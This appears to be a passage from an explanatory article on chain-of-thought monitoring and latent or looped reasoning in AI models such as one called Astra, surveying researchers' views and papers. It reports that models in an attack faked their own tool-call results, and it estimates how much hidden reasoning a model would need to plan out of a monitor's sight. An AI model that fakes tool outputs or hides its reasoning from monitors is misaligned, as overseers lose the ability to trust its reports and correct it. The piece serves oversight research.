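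Opinions differ on how much hidden computation is dangerous. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed in an earlier forecast to count a model as text-based if it never took more than 100,000 steps without passing through something like words. By Roger's count, which is coarser than Redwood Research's, GPT-3 took about 400 steps per pass, so its layers could run 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks this limit is far too generous. Circuit theory experts he consulted told him that limiting a computation's depth constrains it only if the limit is very low. He compares setting a loose limit to claiming to monitor a model without giving the error rate.

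The Hugging Face attack lowered one person's estimate of how much hidden reasoning a model would need to escape notice. The models had faked the results of their own tool calls, which are the commands a model sends to other software. A model would need only enough hidden reasoning to fake a tool call, and could then do the rest of its planning where no monitor would look. One guess, in the essay on Astra, is that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough for this, but that ten or twenty times might be.

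### How far the method might spread

Apart from Astra, the leading models still seem to reason mainly in words. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether they will move to latent reasoning. The paper studies another design that could hide reasoning, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word. It describes reasoning in natural language as "a strong local optimum" because pretraining on human text leaves a model good at it, and getting a model to reason entirely in numbers would probably take a lot of further training.

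Technical limits may help as well. According to an AI-written summary in the essay on Astra, loop counts have fallen as looped models have grown. A model with 3.5 billion weights trained with an average of 32 loops, while the largest in the literature, with 20 billion, used two. A small number of loops may be the most efficient. But the essay's author had not read most of the papers, the summary covers academic models far smaller than Astra, and nobody has published a test at Astra's scale.

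Developers still have reasons to train models to reason without writing it out. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a rival can train a cheaper model on the reasoning that a leading model writes, but can't copy reasoning that never appears in the output. The paper predicts that developers will train future models specifically for hidden computation. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts".

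Monitoring might still be possible if models stopped reasoning in text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numbers, and tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. On mathematics problems, a monitor trained on text translated from the internal numbers did about as well as one that read ordinary written reasoning. It did worse than the ordinary monitor on question answering, and worse still on unfamiliar questions. Someone also has to build and check a translator for each kind of model, whereas written reasoning needs none as long as it stays in English.

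If latent reasoning took over, the table of scores would change mainly in its first row, which would lose the gain that Korbak called lucky. People could still state their requirements in words and test the results as before, and formal proof would remain about as far off as it is now.

OpenAI's decision suggests that checkability now has some influence on design, since the company apparently limited the loops to keep the reasoning readable. It had also promised to protect monitoring, and it disclosed the decline when it released the model. This is close to what Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025, which was that developers measure how well people can monitor each model and explain in its documentation any decision to use a design without readable reasoning. Redwood Research also wants companies to publish the depth of their models.

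Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has asked whether a company could train a model to use many loops, release it with a low limit, and raise the limit later with a little extra training when a competitor gets ahead. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI had promised to publish more about Astra's design, and it could easily answer Greenblatt's question.
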